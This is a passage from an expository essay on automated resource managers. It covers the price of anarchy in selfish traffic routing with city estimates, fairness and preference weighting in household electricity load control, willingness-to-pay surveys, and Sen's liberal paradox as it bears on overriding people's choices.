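| Its square | 42% | 20 min | 37 min | 1.63 |
| Its cube | 37% | 15 min | 32 min | 1.90 |
| Its fourth power | 33% | 12 min | 28 min | 2.15 |

The ratios for squares and cubes match the general bounds in the textbook *Transportation Network Analysis, Volume I* (2025). Monnot, Benita and Piliouras (2017), in *Routing Games in the Wild*, give 2.15 as the bound for fourth powers, which engineers often use to model roads. At that steepness, central control would more than halve the average journey time. It would also make a third of the drivers travel five times as long as everyone else, so control treats drivers most unequally in the cases where it gains the most.

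The worst case has no upper limit and keeps growing as the delay curve gets steeper, according to *When is selfish routing bad?* (2017). In *On the Tragedy of the Commons in Heterogeneous Distributed Resource Allocation*, Kishor and Niyogi (2026) prove that the price of anarchy can also be arbitrarily large when users send jobs to shared computer servers, because users crowd onto the fastest servers and leave slower ones underused. In the paper's model, response time is inversely proportional to a server's spare capacity, so it becomes ten times as long when spare capacity falls from 10% to 1%.

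*When is selfish routing bad?* points out that such extremes need a finely tuned amount of traffic. If Pigou's original roads had half as many drivers, all of them would take the narrow road and need 30 minutes, which no software could improve on. With ten times the original number, the narrow road fills until it takes an hour, the other drivers use the wide one, and optimal routing would lower the average journey time by only a minute and a half. The ratio is close to 1 again, although journeys take twice as long as they did in light traffic. Monnot and colleagues therefore warn that a city stuck in traffic jams can have a price of anarchy near 1. Rerouting would not help such a city much, and it may instead need fewer cars or better trains.

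Street layout matters surprisingly little to the worst case, as Roughgarden (2002) showed in *The Price of Anarchy is Independent of the Network Topology*. His model assumes that drivers will take any route, however roundabout, if it is quick. *Data-Driven Models of Selfish Routing* (Benita, Bilò and colleagues, 2020) assumes that commuters consider only routes not much longer than the shortest one, and finds that street layout then does matter. A general bound is therefore a poor substitute for an estimate made for the specific city.

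### Estimates for real cities

To estimate the price of anarchy in a city, researchers need to know how many people travel between each pair of places and how each road slows down as it fills. They can then compute the equilibrium and the optimum and compare them. Published figures differ widely, mostly because researchers estimated these inputs in different ways.

Youn and colleagues modelled the main roads of Boston, London and New York. In their formula, a journey on a road at its rated capacity takes 20% longer than on an empty one. The delay grows with the tenth power of traffic, so at 20% above capacity the journey takes more than twice as long as on an empty road. They sent all the traffic from one place to another and varied the volume. The price of anarchy peaked at 1.30 in Boston, for 10,000 vehicles an hour from Harvard Square to Boston Common, and at 1.24 in London and 1.28 in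 New York. A ratio of 1.30 means that coordination would save 23% of drivers' travel time, although Youn and colleagues describe it as drivers wasting 30% of that time. The gain is smaller at other traffic volumes and disappears in very light traffic.

Another paper called *The Price of Anarchy in Transportation Networks* (Zhang, Pourazarm and colleagues, 2016) used traffic data from eastern Massachusetts to infer drivers' destinations and preferences. Monnot and colleagues put the average of the resulting price of anarchy estimates at about 1.5.

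In Singapore, Monnot and colleagues measured journeys instead of modelling them. Thousands of students carried sensors that recorded their location every 13 seconds, and the researchers compared their morning trips to school with Google's travel times for light traffic. The trips took 1.34 times as long overall, 1.18 times by public transport and 1.86 times by car. Even a perfect controller could not make busy roads faster than nearly empty ones, so the price of anarchy must be lower than these figures. Most of the delay for cars could come from congestion that no choice of routes would remove.

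*How bad is selfish routing in practice?* (2017), an earlier version of the study, gave a range of 1.11 to 1.22, and 1.40 to 1.94 for cars, by treating Google's directions as the optimum. This doesn't measure the gain from central control, because Google estimates how long one trip would take in the traffic everyone else creates, whereas a central controller would change everyone's route and therefore the travel times.

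The sensor data also showed a gain that requires no central control. Monnot and colleagues grouped students who lived near each other and left for the same school at about the same time, by the same kind of transport. Students who were not the fastest in their group took a median of 4 minutes 40 seconds longer than the fastest. Some probably had reasons for the slower trip, such as a cheaper or cooler route. Others needed only better information to save time by copying a neighbour.

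Çolak, Lima and González (2016), in *Understanding congested travel in urban areas*, come closest to estimating what a citywide route controller would achieve. They worked out commuting trips from mobile phone records, mapped them onto digital road maps of five cities, and computed the average morning journey time on empty roads, at equilibrium and at the optimum. The ratios in the table are calculated from their averages.

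| City | Empty roads | Free choice | Optimum | Gain | Price of anarchy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rio de Janeiro | 20.6 min | 34.7 min | 32.1 min | 2.6 min | 1.08 |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 21.1 min | 33.6 min | 31.0 min | 2.6 min | 1.08 |
| Boston | 19.3 min | 27.5 min | 26.2 min | 1.3 min | 1.05 |
| Lisbon | 22.4 min | 30.4 min | 28.3 min | 2.1 min | 1.07 |
| Porto | 15.3 min | 19.3 min | 18.2 min | 1.1 min | 1.06 |

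Boston's ratio of 1.05 is far below the peak of 1.30 that Youn and colleagues found there. Much of the difference probably comes from the trips, because real commuters start and finish all over the city, and only some face the combination of roads and traffic in which free choice adds delay. Çolak and colleagues' model also tends to predict longer journeys than an online map service does, so the gains could be a little smaller. For most purposes, their range of 5 to 8% is a better starting point than the theoretical bounds or the peak values.

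A saving of one to three minutes is hard for a driver to notice because, as Çolak and colleagues observe, it is smaller than the ordinary variation caused by weather, events and traffic lights. These savings add up across a city, but 72% to 84% of the time lost to congestion would remain even under perfect control. Çolak and colleagues contrast this with earlier work in which a well-targeted 1% cut in demand reduced travel times by 18%.

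The averages also don't show that some drivers gain at the expense of others. In all five cities, more people gain than lose, and tens of thousands of vehicles save ten minutes, while others take longer. The researchers say it is an open question how the gains and losses fall across income groups. They also tried a milder scheme, in which the software gives only a fraction of the full weight to the delay a driver imposes on others. In a small example network, a weight of 10% achieved 40% of the possible saving, and 20% achieved 60%. In the five cities, too, a modest weight produced a large part of the benefit, with smaller individual losses.

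### Evidence from navigation services

All of these estimates assume that drivers already find the quickest route, an assumption that navigation apps have made more realistic. *The impact of digital navigation on travel behaviour* describes a study that used data from the navigation app Waze to model traffic in Rio de Janeiro around the 2016 Olympics. It compared drivers taking their usual routes, the quickest routes for themselves, and the best routes for everyone together. Usual routes took up to 7% longer during the Games than either alternative. Most of the available benefit came from telling people about the traffic, and it is unclear whether coordinating them would have added anything.

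Recent work on coordinated navigation mostly relies on simulations. *An LLM-Powered Cooperative Framework for Large-Scale Multi-Vehicle Navigation* (2025) reports much less congestion in a simulated New York when its software directs the vehicles than when a standard shortest-path program does. In *Routing Guidance for Emerging Transportation Systems with Improved Dynamic Trip Equity*, Bai, Li and colleagues (2025) simulated 1,000 vehicles in Boston and found that their routing made trips about 11.4% more equitable, by their own measure, than shortest routes did. Shortest routes are a weak baseline, though, because many drivers with live traffic information already avoid the worst queues. A coordinated system is an improvement only if it does better than those drivers.

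*Routing Around the Queue* (2026) shows how much such results depend on the traffic. It simulated an "eco-routing" system, which chooses routes to save fuel, on a network with a direct road and a bypass 6% longer. In light traffic the system made no measurable difference. In heavy traffic, when queues had increased the travel time on the direct road from 161 seconds to 339, it achieved a fleet-wide reduction of 3.28%. The paper concludes that the most such a system can achieve is "set by how bad the status quo currently is".

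A successful small pilot does not show that central control would work across a city, because drivers who switch routes change the traffic for everyone else. *The Evolution of Eco-routing under Population Growth* (2026) cites earlier research in which emissions fell in some cities and rose in others as more drivers adopted eco-routing. The effect of switching on other drivers also makes it hard to run a trial that assigns only some drivers to the system. If assigned drivers leave a crowded road, the comparison group speeds up, and the trial understates the benefit. A service could instead coordinate the whole city in randomly chosen weeks and let all drivers choose their own routes in the others.

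### Limiting how long a detour may be

Jahn, Möhring and colleagues (2002), in *System-Optimal Routing of Traffic Flows with User Constraints in Networks with Congestion*, proposed a compromise between free choice and full control. The software still minimises total travel time, but under a constraint on every route it assigns:

length of the assigned route ≤ (1 + ε) × length of the shortest route for that trip

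With ε at 0.2, the software may not assign anyone a route more than 20% longer than the shortest. Someone has to define "length" before it runs, because actual travel times depend on the routes it is about to assign. Lecture slides from MIT (2004) give distance and travel time on empty roads as two of the options. *Efficiency and Fairness of System-Optimal Routing with User Constraints* (Schulz, 2006) shows that the results are efficient and fair when length means travel time at equilibrium.

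That definition can decide whether central control gains anything. If length is measured on empty roads, Pigou's narrow road takes no time, so the wide road is infinitely longer and any limit rules it out. Everyone stays on the narrow road and nothing is gained. If length is measured at equilibrium, both roads take an hour, so they count as equally long and even the strictest limit allows the full optimum. The drivers sent to the wide road are then no slower than under free choice, although they arrive half an hour after the others.

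A designer who objects to that half-hour could limit the difference in actual travel times instead. If nobody may take more than 20% longer than anyone else, the narrow road must take at least 50 minutes, so five-sixths of the drivers must use it. The average is then 51.7 minutes, which keeps 56% of the 15-minute gain. A limit of 50% keeps 89% of the gain, and a limit of 100% keeps all of it. The early reroutings save the most time, so the designer can forbid the most unequal assignments and lose fairly little of the gain.

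Real networks offer many more routes, so the percentages will differ. Jahn and colleagues tested their method on real networks, and the journal version, *System optimal routing of traffic flows with user constraints*, reports that capped routing performed better than free choice and was fairer than the uncapped optimum. How much of the gain remains under a cap depends on the city's roads, its traffic and the definition of length, so the designer should compute it for several limits before choosing one. If Benita and colleagues are right that commuters do not consider long detours, a moderate cap may not reduce the gain in practice, because drivers would have ignored the longer assignments anyway.

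### Before restricting choice

Before an automated manager takes a choice away, its designer should estimate how much it would improve on free choice by well-informed people with the ordinary alternatives available to them. The choice of baseline can decide whether a system seems to work, as in the Zurich heating trial. For roads, the baseline should assume that drivers have live traffic information and that a barrier closes any street like Braess's shortcut. Only the gain over this baseline can justify overriding people's routes. A gain of a minute or two on a half-hour journey, as in the five cities, also has to be worth the cost of the software, tracking and enforcement.

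The estimate should show who receives the gain. In Pigou's optimum, drivers save an average of 15 minutes, but half of them save 30 minutes and the other half, on the wide road, save nothing. A driver on the wide road is no worse off than under free choice, but she could save almost half an hour every day by switching roads while everyone else obeys. If a report gives only the average saving, readers will not see why she keeps trying to switch.

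It also matters whether the same people take the slow road each time. If the software swapped the two groups every day, everyone would average 45 minutes over two days and be better off than under free choice, without any toll. Each driver would still be tempted to switch on her slow day, so the scheme would need enforcement or a good deal of trust. But she could check from her own journeys that she got the fast road as often as anyone else. If the optimum instead always sends drivers from one neighbourhood the long way round, the average saving can be the same, but those drivers bear the delay every morning.

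## Writing people's preferences into the objective

Suppose three households, A, B and C, share a power line that can carry 10 kilowatts. A wants 6 kilowatts, B wants 5 and C wants 3, which adds up to 14. Each kilowatt is worth 1 point to A, 2 to B and 3 to C. An automated manager has to cut 4 kilowatts, and the table shows three rules it could follow.

| Rule | Home A | Home B | Home C | Total value |
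|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest total value | 2 kW | 5 kW | 3 kW | 21 points |
| Equal cap | 3.5 kW | 3.5 kW | 3 kW | 19.5 points |
| Proportional cuts | 4.3 kW | 3.6 kW | 2.1 kW | 17.9 points |

All three rules keep the line at exactly 10 kilowatts, so the stability limit does not determine which homes lose power. Maximising total value cuts only home A's power. An equal cap of 3.5 kilowatts does not affect home C, whose demand is already below the cap. Proportional cuts reduce every home's power by 29%, including that of the home whose residents value it most.

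Maximising total value gives the highest total, but who gets the power depends on the points assigned to each home's kilowatts. If home A's kilowatts were worth 4 points each instead of 1, the same rule would give A all 6, C all 3, and B the one kilowatt left over. A designer who writes preferences into the objective function therefore needs to know where the points come from and whether a point in one home means the same as a point in another.

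### Where the value numbers come from

If the system asks people how much they value each kilowatt, home A gains by answering "4" whatever the truth is. If its kilowatts are really worth 1 point each, the resulting split of 6, 1 and 3 kilowatts has a true value of 17 points, which is less than proportional cuts achieve with no information about value. Under proportional cuts, A gains by exaggerating how much it wants. If it claims to want 12 kilowatts, the requests add up to 20, everyone gets half of what they asked for, and A gets the 6 it really wants. Neither lie helps A under the equal cap, because it still gets 3.5 kilowatts.

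Honest answers can mislead too, because many people know little about their own electricity use. *Peak Load Habits for Sale?* (Broberg, Brännlund and Persson) surveyed 1,007 Swedish homeowners in 2017. Almost 30% did not know the rating of their main fuse, and 77% said they had no understanding of how it limits the power they can draw. The survey then asked the same people what payment they would want for a limit on that power. Wording also affects people's answers. A working paper from the project, *Consumer Preferences and Soft Load Control on the Swedish Electricity Market* (Broberg, Brännlund and Persson, 2017), reports that a pro-environmental message made people more likely to join a scheme with frequent control, but no more tolerant of hard limits in general.

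Engineers often prefer to infer preferences from measurements. Hall, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Welfarist Control Design* that designers can trust measured stand-ins for preferences because nobody can misreport them. That is true of a single meter reading, but people can change what the meter measures. If January's consumption sets each home's share for February, the residents of home A have a reason to leave their heaters on in January.

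Past behaviour also reflects the limits people lived under. Home C may draw 3 kilowatts because its old fuse blows above that, or because the family can't afford to heat another room. Suppose the family would otherwise want 5. Proportional cuts would leave them with 3.1 kilowatts if based on what they want, but 2.1 if based on their meter history, so the earlier limit would reduce their share.

Using willingness to pay to measure preferences discourages exaggeration, because exaggerating costs money. But willingness to pay depends on people's wealth as well as their needs. If home A will pay 60 cents a kilowatt-hour to heat a swimming pool, and home C can spare only 30 cents to heat a child's bedroom, software that scores requests by these amounts will heat the pool first.

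Some needs don't show up in any of these sources. *Household appliance prioritization under limited access to electricity* notes that households differ in how far they can shift their electricity use, and that the gendered organisation of everyday life affects this. A meter may show that a washing machine ran at 6 pm, but not who loaded it or whether they could have done it at another time.

### Comparing one home's points with another's

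Even if all three homes know exactly what they want and answer honestly, home A may give points more sparingly than home C. If A multiplied all its points by 4, its preferences would be the same, since it would still value its second kilowatt as much as its first. But the largest-total rule would raise its share from 2 kilowatts to 6. Economists call this the problem of interpersonal comparison.

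Each person could rank the possible outcomes rather than give them points. Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more outcomes, no rule can turn everyone's rankings into a collective ranking and meet three modest conditions: if everyone prefers one outcome to another, the collective ranking must agree; the order of two outcomes must depend only on how people rank those two; and no single person's ranking may always determine the collective one. Amartya Sen later showed that acceptable rules exist if some comparisons of welfare between people are possible.

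Hall and colleagues turn these results into a design method. They call it welfarist because it judges an outcome only by how well off it leaves each person. The designer first states which comparisons between people she can justify, which limits the rules she may use. The table applies three of their cases to the three homes.

| What the designer can compare | Rule that fits | A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
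| Gains in different homes, point for point | Largest sum of gains | 2, 5, 3 kW |
| Only gains within each home | Largest product of gains | 3.5, 3.5, 3 kW |
| Only which home is worse off | Smallest loss for the worst-hit home | 3.8, 3.9, 2.3 kW |

The product rule chooses the allocation with the largest product of the homes' gains over some benchmark, which in the table is having no power. If the homes receive x, y and z kilowatts, their gains are x, 2y and 3z points, and the product is 6xyz. Multiplying A's points by 4 changes the product to 24xyz for every allocation, so the rule still chooses the same one. Here that is the equal cap, which makes the three shares as equal as the homes' wishes allow.

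The rule does not compare how strongly different homes need power. If home C valued its kilowatts fifty times as much as its neighbours did, it would get no more than before. The designer should therefore use a constraint, rather than rely on the points, to guarantee power to a household that depends on a medical device.

The product rule also needs a benchmark, which people can disagree about. Suppose an old contract guarantees home A 3 kilowatts and the other homes only 1 each. With these guarantees as the benchmark, A's share rises from 3.5 to about 4.7 kilowatts. But a well-chosen benchmark can make preferences easier to measure. Hall and colleagues describe a grid operator who must limit solar panels. A household uses its solar power first to replace expensive grid electricity, then for less important purposes, and exports the rest. The operator can't know how much the household values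 the power it uses itself. But if the benchmark is zero exports and the cuts affect only exports, the export meter provides all the information the product rule requires.

Minimising the loss of the worst-hit home follows an idea of the philosopher John Rawls, who gave priority to the people who are worst off. Under this rule, each home in the table loses about 2.2 points compared with getting everything it wanted. If "worst off" instead means having the fewest total points, the rule gives every home 5.5 points. Home A then needs 5.5 kilowatts, more than half the line's capacity, because it gets so few points from each kilowatt. Hall and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulated video service with three viewers. Maximising the sum gave all the transmission power to the viewers who could use it most efficiently. Protecting the worst-off viewer pushed towards equal frame rates, however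 inefficient that was.

Rescaling everyone's costs by the gap between their best and worst outcomes, in order to count people equally, can reduce someone's influence because they strongly dislike a plan that nobody will use. Hall and colleagues show this with two people and three plans. The first plan costs them 2 and 4, the second costs them 4 and 2, and the third costs each of them 3. The first two plans tie. If the third plan instead costs the first person 1 and the second person 8, the first person's range grows from 2 to 3 and the second person's from 2 to 6. Each unit of the second person's cost then counts half as much as the first person's, so the software picks the first plan, which costs the second person 4 instead of 2.

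### Weighing comfort against the cost to the system

In the three-home example the line's capacity was fixed. More often, a system could accommodate people's wishes at some extra cost. A common approach is to minimise a weighted sum of that cost and people's discomfort:

(1 − β) × system cost + β × discomfort

The weight β lies between 0 and 1 and plays the same role as the price per degree-hour in the earlier thermostat example. At 0.5, a unit of discomfort counts as much as a unit of system cost. At 0.3, it counts as much as about 0.43 units of system cost (0.3/0.7).

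*Cooperative Flexibility Exchange* (Khalid and Pournaras, 2025) used simulation to look for a good value of β. The load profiles for its 1,000 homes came from simulated power flows in the American Pacific Northwest, and each covered 12 hours in five-minute slots. Each home had ten possible plans. One was its original profile, which counted as its preferred plan. The researchers made the other nine by swapping or shuffling the original values, so total energy use stayed the same. A software agent for each home then picked the plan with the lowest weighted sum, and the agents revised their choices over 50 rounds as they learned what the others had picked.

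Khalid and Pournaras plotted average comfort against the system's inefficiency and found that the curve bent where the weight on comfort, β, was 0.3. Below that, increasing the weight improved comfort noticeably and raised inefficiency only slightly. Above it, comfort improved more slowly and inefficiency rose faster. They call 0.3 a balanced operating point and describe the bend as "a principled way to select β".

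The bend shows a designer where extra comfort starts to require a large loss of efficiency. But the figure of 0.3 applies only to the units in which the study measured inefficiency and discomfort. If the same inefficiency had been recorded in units a tenth of the size, the same plans would have appeared at a weight of about 0.81. A designer who copies 0.3 into another system may therefore get a very different compromise between efficiency and comfort.

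The discomfort score is also crude. The software compares the chosen plan with the preferred one slot by slot, squares the differences, averages them and takes the square root. Nobody asked households how much they would mind different delays, and the formula counts boiling a kettle five minutes late as much as boiling it six hours late, because either way one slot has too little power and another too much.

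The curve's main limitation is that it shows only average comfort, not how discomfort is shared. Khalid and Pournaras measured this in two ways, with conflicting results. As the weight on comfort rises, the standard deviation of discomfort falls, which suggests a fairer result, but the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality relative to the average, rises. For example, suppose the discomfort of two homes falls from 6 and 10 to 0 and 2. The standard deviation drops from 2 to 1, but the Gini coefficient rises from 0.125 to 0.5 because one home now has all the remaining discomfort. Both homes are better off, but whether the result is fairer depends on how the designer defines fairness.

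Some of the inequality comes from the software's own structure, a tree that the agents pass information up and down. At a weight of 0.75, agents near the top came close to their best possible comfort, while those at the bottom had fewer chances to improve. If a utility used such a system and never rearranged the tree, some households could do worse every day because of their position in it.

β is also difficult to interpret. In the model it describes how selfish each household is, and Khalid and Pournaras suggest estimating it from past participation and responses to incentives. But how much discomfort people will put up with doesn't determine how much that discomfort ought to count, since a household that never refuses a delay may need the money.

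The study's more useful idea may be to let homes swap time slots after the plans are chosen, provided at least one home gains and neither loses. When the plans had been chosen without regard to comfort, more than 80% of homes still had something to gain, and about 60% found a match. In the simulation, these swaps did not reduce the system's efficiency. It makes sense to look for such swaps before asking anyone to give up comfort for the grid. Real appliances would allow fewer of them, as Khalid and Pournaras acknowledge, because a home can't trade away ten minutes from the middle of a washing machine's cycle.

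### Adding fairness as a third goal

If a weighted sum of cost and comfort can concentrate discomfort on a few people, the designer could add a term for how unequally it is distributed. Nikolíc, Zuziak and Pournaras (2026) do this in *The Optimization Trilemma* with three weights that add up to 1, applied to system cost, average discomfort and the standard deviation of discomfort. They tried all 5,151 combinations in steps of 0.01 on artificial data, household electricity data and records of bike-share trips.

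Optimising for efficiency alone left some participants with much more discomfort than others. Optimising for fairness alone made their discomfort much more similar and, according to the researchers, preserved a significant part of the efficiency. Based on these data, much of the inequality was avoidable.

But the weights were hard to use because system cost had much larger numerical values than the other two terms and dominated the sum. The researchers could best control the trade-off with weights between 0.9 and 1. An official who reads that comfort has a weight of 0.5 would probably take it for an even compromise, although comfort might have almost no effect on the software's decisions. Designers can avoid this by publishing each weight with its effect, such as how many extra hours of delay it causes.

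The preferences in the electricity data are again an assumption. A home's original profile has a discomfort of 0. Swapping 15 pairs of values raises the score to 0.93, swapping 30 pairs raises it to 0.97, and shuffling the entire 12 hours raises it to 0.99. Because a modest rearrangement scores nearly as badly as a complete shuffle, the software does little more than count how many homes keep their original plan. For the bike-share data, the researchers treated all trips by people with the same postcode, birth year and gender as one person's, and scored each trip by how unlikely that person was to make it. Under this method, somebody who never cycles to a station because it is always empty would appear not to want to go there.

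A fairness term can also make everyone worse off. Hall and colleagues compare a plan that places burdens of 1 and 2 on two people with one that places a burden of 3 on each. The second is worse for both, but it scores better on the Gini coefficient because the burdens are equal. The three-weight formula has the same weakness. If the burdens are measured as discomfort, the first plan has an average of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and the second has 3 and 0. If the system cost is the same, the second plan scores better whenever the weight on fairness is more than three times the weight on average discomfort. A designer can prevent this by having the software reject any plan when another feasible plan is better for everyone.

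The period over which the software measures fairness also matters. In another of Hall and colleagues' examples, a task comes up twice. Giving it to one person puts a burden of 10 on that person and none on the other, while splitting it puts a burden of 8 on each. Splitting is better if the aim is to protect the worse-off person each time, because 8 is less than 10. Over both occasions, though, splitting gives each person a total burden of 16, while taking turns gives each only 10. Similarly, requiring fairness among the three homes every evening rules out taking turns, but requiring it only over the winter allows some very cold evenings. Taking turns also works only if the homes' turns fall on similarly cold evenings, since Home C would gain little from having its heating protected during a mild week.

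### What households ask to be paid

Simulations can show the effect of a weight, but not how much people mind having their appliances controlled. Economists study this with choice experiments, in which people choose between hypothetical contracts that differ in several respects, including a payment. The extra payment people require to accept a stricter contract is an estimate, in money, of how much they mind the extra restriction.

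Broberg and Persson (2016), in *Is our everyday comfort for sale?*, ran such an experiment online in Sweden. The contracts varied in how far an outside party could control a household's heating and its other electricity use, and in whether information about that use would be shared. People wanted up to thousands of kronor to accept a contract with several kinds of control. In preliminary results from almost a thousand respondents, people wanted about 643 kronor (€71) a year to accept control of their heating from 5 to 8 pm, but no statistically significant payment for control in the morning. For control of dishwashers, washing machines and underfloor heating, they wanted 833 kronor a year for mornings and 1,409 for evenings. They wanted another 243 a year to share anonymous data about their household's use.

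In those preliminary results, 39% of respondents kept the existing contract in all six choices. They refused only the prices on offer and might have accepted others, and some may have picked the familiar option to save effort. Older people, people with higher incomes and people in flats were more likely to keep the existing contract, while people with a university degree, green views or an interest in politics were less likely to. The effect of income is a problem for a designer who buys flexibility at the lowest price, because the scheme will tend to recruit people who need the money, even if they mind the discomfort as much as anyone else.

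The later survey behind *Peak Load Habits for Sale?* tested a different kind of control, a cap on the total power that a home's high-power appliances could draw. If the household exceeded the cap, the main fuse would blow. Each respondent made eight choices between two such contracts and their current one. The caps ranged from 2,000 to 5,000 watts and applied for half an hour to three hours on 5 to 20 winter weekdays, in return for payments of 300 to 2,500 kronor.

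Tightening the cap from 5,000 to 3,500 watts made no clear difference to the payment people wanted, but tightening it to 2,000 watts raised that payment by an average of 576 kronor. The estimates also imply that a three-hour limit would require about 1,000 kronor more than a half-hour one. People varied widely around these averages. For the 2,000-watt cap, the standard deviation is around 1,200 kronor, about twice the average. In the statistical model, a payment equal to the average would leave half the households undercompensated for the tighter cap.

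The wording of the question can change the answer severalfold. Broberg and colleagues note that people usually demand much more to give something up than they would pay to obtain it. They cite an earlier Swedish survey in which 90% of respondents would pay nothing to avoid a one-hour power cut. Broberg and colleagues instead asked what compensation people would accept, because joining a scheme is voluntary and the household already has an electricity contract. That is sensible for a voluntary scheme, but it assumes that households are entitled to the power at 6 pm. A designer who asks what they would pay to keep their supply assumes that they are not.

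Newer surveys suggest that the price put on discomfort should also vary with its level. In Rigaux, Hamels and Ovaere, *Survey evidence on cost-effective residential flexibility contracts* (2025), around 70% of some 3,000 households were willing to let a scheme shift the use of electric cars or heat pumps. Car owners put almost no value on remaining range above 100 kilometres, but valued each kilometre below that at about 40 cents. Leaving a car with 160 kilometres of range instead of 200 would therefore cost its owner almost nothing, while leaving it with 60 instead of 100 would cost about €16. An objective function with one fixed price per kilometre would treat the two cases alike. A better one would start the penalty at 100 kilometres or let owners set their own minimum.

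*What Will You Accept?* (Liepold and Madlener, 2025), the largest of the recent surveys, covered 10,346 people in Germany, Austria and Switzerland. It varied the payment, the frequency and length of the interventions, the device under control and the household's control options. A conference summary, *Eliciting Occupants’ Preferences for Direct Load Control in Residential Buildings*, reports that the payment and the type of device mattered most, and that preferences varied with socio-economic position. A single discomfort weight for all devices and households would miss both differences.

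Physical discomfort may not explain all the money people ask for. The estimates in *Peak Load Habits for Sale?* imply that even the mildest contract, which caps power at 5,000 watts for half an hour on five days, would have to pay an average of roughly 1,000 to 1,300 kronor for people to like it as much as their current one. Yet by the researchers' rough calculation, only 45% of households would have to cut back at all under that cap. The rest may have wanted payment for the risk of a blown fuse, the trouble of an unfamiliar contract, or the loss of the option to use more power if they needed it one evening. Some may simply have disliked having someone else set the limit, although the freedom to choose which appliances to run under the cap had no clear value to the average respondent.

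## Counting the loss of choice itself

Suppose a household in Seattle was going to turn its thermostat down from 71 to 69 at 5 pm because everyone was going out, but the utility's software makes the change a minute earlier. The rooms are as warm as the household wanted, so an objective function that scores satisfied preferences would show no loss. The household could complain only that somebody else made the decision. The Swedish homeowners who wanted payment for a power cap they would never have reached may have had a similar objection.

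A designer needs to know whether the complaint has any merit, because if it does, better prediction can't resolve it and the designer has to provide for choice separately.

### Sen's two readers and one book

Sen (1970) proved in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* that efficiency and private choice can conflict even when a designer asks for very little of either. He thought society should let you decide private matters, such as the colour of your walls or whether you sleep on your back or your belly, even if most people would like to interfere.

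Sen looked for a rule that turns individuals' rankings of the options into a ranking for society, from which society can pick a best option. The rule must work whatever rankings people have. If everyone prefers one option to another, society must rank the preferred option higher, which is the weak Pareto form of efficiency. The last condition, which Sen called minimal liberalism, is that at least two people must each have a private matter, meaning a pair of options that society ranks as that person does.

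To show that no rule can do all this, he imagined one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover* and two people, Prude and Lewd. Prude would prefer that nobody read it, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd read it. Lewd would enjoy reading it, but would enjoy it even more if Prude had to read it.

| | Likes best | Next | Likes least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
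| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

Whether Prude or nobody reads the book is Prude's own matter, so society must follow Prude's preference and rank "nobody" above "Prude". Whether Lewd or nobody reads it is Lewd's own matter, so society must rank "Lewd" above "nobody". But both prefer Prude reading it to Lewd reading it, so by the Pareto condition society must rank "Prude" above "Lewd". These three rankings form a cycle, as described in the account of the paradox on Econlib, an online economics library. Whichever outcome society picks, one of the conditions ranks another outcome above it.

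The two private matters share an option here, but a cycle can also arise when they don't. One person might decide between w and x, and another between y and z. Suppose the first prefers w to x, the second prefers y to z, and both prefer x to y and z to w. Society must then rank w above x, x above y, y above z, and z above w, which is a cycle.

Sen's theorem applies to an objective function that adds up people's points. Suppose Prude gives 10 points to nobody reading the book, 4 to reading it himself and 0 to Lewd reading it, while Lewd gives 10 to Prude reading it, 6 to reading it himself and 0 to nobody reading it. The totals are 14 for Prude reading, 10 for nobody and 6 for Lewd, so the software assigns the book to Prude, although he would rather nobody read it. Such a function can always produce an answer, and it never ranks an option below one that everybody likes less. By the theorem,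 it must therefore sometimes decide a person's private matters against their wishes.

The theorem doesn't show that this will happen often. The cycle arises only because Prude and Lewd each care more about what the other reads than about what they read themselves. Most households care mainly about their own rooms, so a heating programme will seldom produce such a cycle. It is more likely in shift scheduling, because people often have views about which hours their colleagues ought to work. The theorem also doesn't show which condition should be given up, and it has no bearing on blackouts, since nobody in the story is in danger.

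Economists and philosophers have tried for half a century to weaken the result. Erasmo, in *The Impossibility of a Paretian (Il)liberal*, describes two main rounds of this debate, in the 1970s and the 1990s. Some later hoped that the conflict might ease if each person could describe the options in their own terms. According to Mapping Ignorance, a science website, the philosopher Hun Chung has proved that the conflict can occur even then.

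### Rights as limits, waivers and permitted actions

The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick replied in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that rights do not belong in society's ranking. People exercise their rights first, and society ranks only the outcomes that remain. Prude exercises his right not to read the book and Lewd exercises his right to read it, which leaves only the outcome in which Lewd reads it. For an automated manager, this means treating rights as constraints. However, both men like this outcome less than the one in which Prude reads the book. Drivers in Braess's town also did worse by choosing freely, but they lost 15 minutes each, whereas Prude and Lewd lose only the satisfaction of controlling each other.

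Both men would gain from a deal in which Prude reads the book and Lewd leaves it alone. Allan Gibbard's *A Pareto-Consistent Libertarian Claim* (1974) allows this by treating rights as waivable. Roughly, a person's right lapses if using it would lead, through other people's claims, to something they like even less than the option they were trying to avoid. If Prude insists that nobody should read the book, Lewd will use his own right to read it, which is the outcome Prude likes least. So Prude waives his right and reads the book himself, and the cycle disappears.

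For an automated manager, the difficulty is who waives the right. Under Gibbard's rule, a waiver follows from Prude's preferences without Prude doing anything. Software with a good model of its customers could work out that they would waive a right, then act as though they had. TempWise customers, by contrast, waived theirs by signing up and could withdraw the waiver by email. Prude's deal would also be hard to enforce. Once Lewd has given up the book, Prude would rather not read it, so somebody would have to watch Prude read it.

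Wulf Gaertner, Prasanta Pattanaik and Kotaro Suzumura questioned Sen's definition of a right in *Individual Rights Revisited* (1992). Their argument can be illustrated with two men who each own a white shirt and a blue one. The first wants their shirts to match, the second wants them to differ, and each chooses without knowing what the other will wear. The first puts on blue and the second puts on white. The first would have preferred that they both wear white. That outcome differs from the actual one only in his own shirt, so under Sen's definition society has failed to respect his right to choose it, even though nobody interfered with him. Gaertner and his co-authors therefore define a right by the actions a person may take. Other people respect the right if they leave the person free to take any of those actions, whatever the outcome.

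Their definition gives the clearest answer to the thermostat case. If the household had a right to set the temperature and had not waived it, the override infringed that right, even though the household would have chosen the same temperature. Someone who is cold because they set the thermostat badly has had no right infringed. The definition still leaves the conflict with efficiency. If Prude is free to leave the book alone and Lewd is free to read it, they will do so, although both would have preferred Prude to read it.

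### What people give up to decide for themselves

An infringement on choice can be real but trivial. Economists have tried to find out how much people mind losing a decision by measuring what they will pay to keep it.

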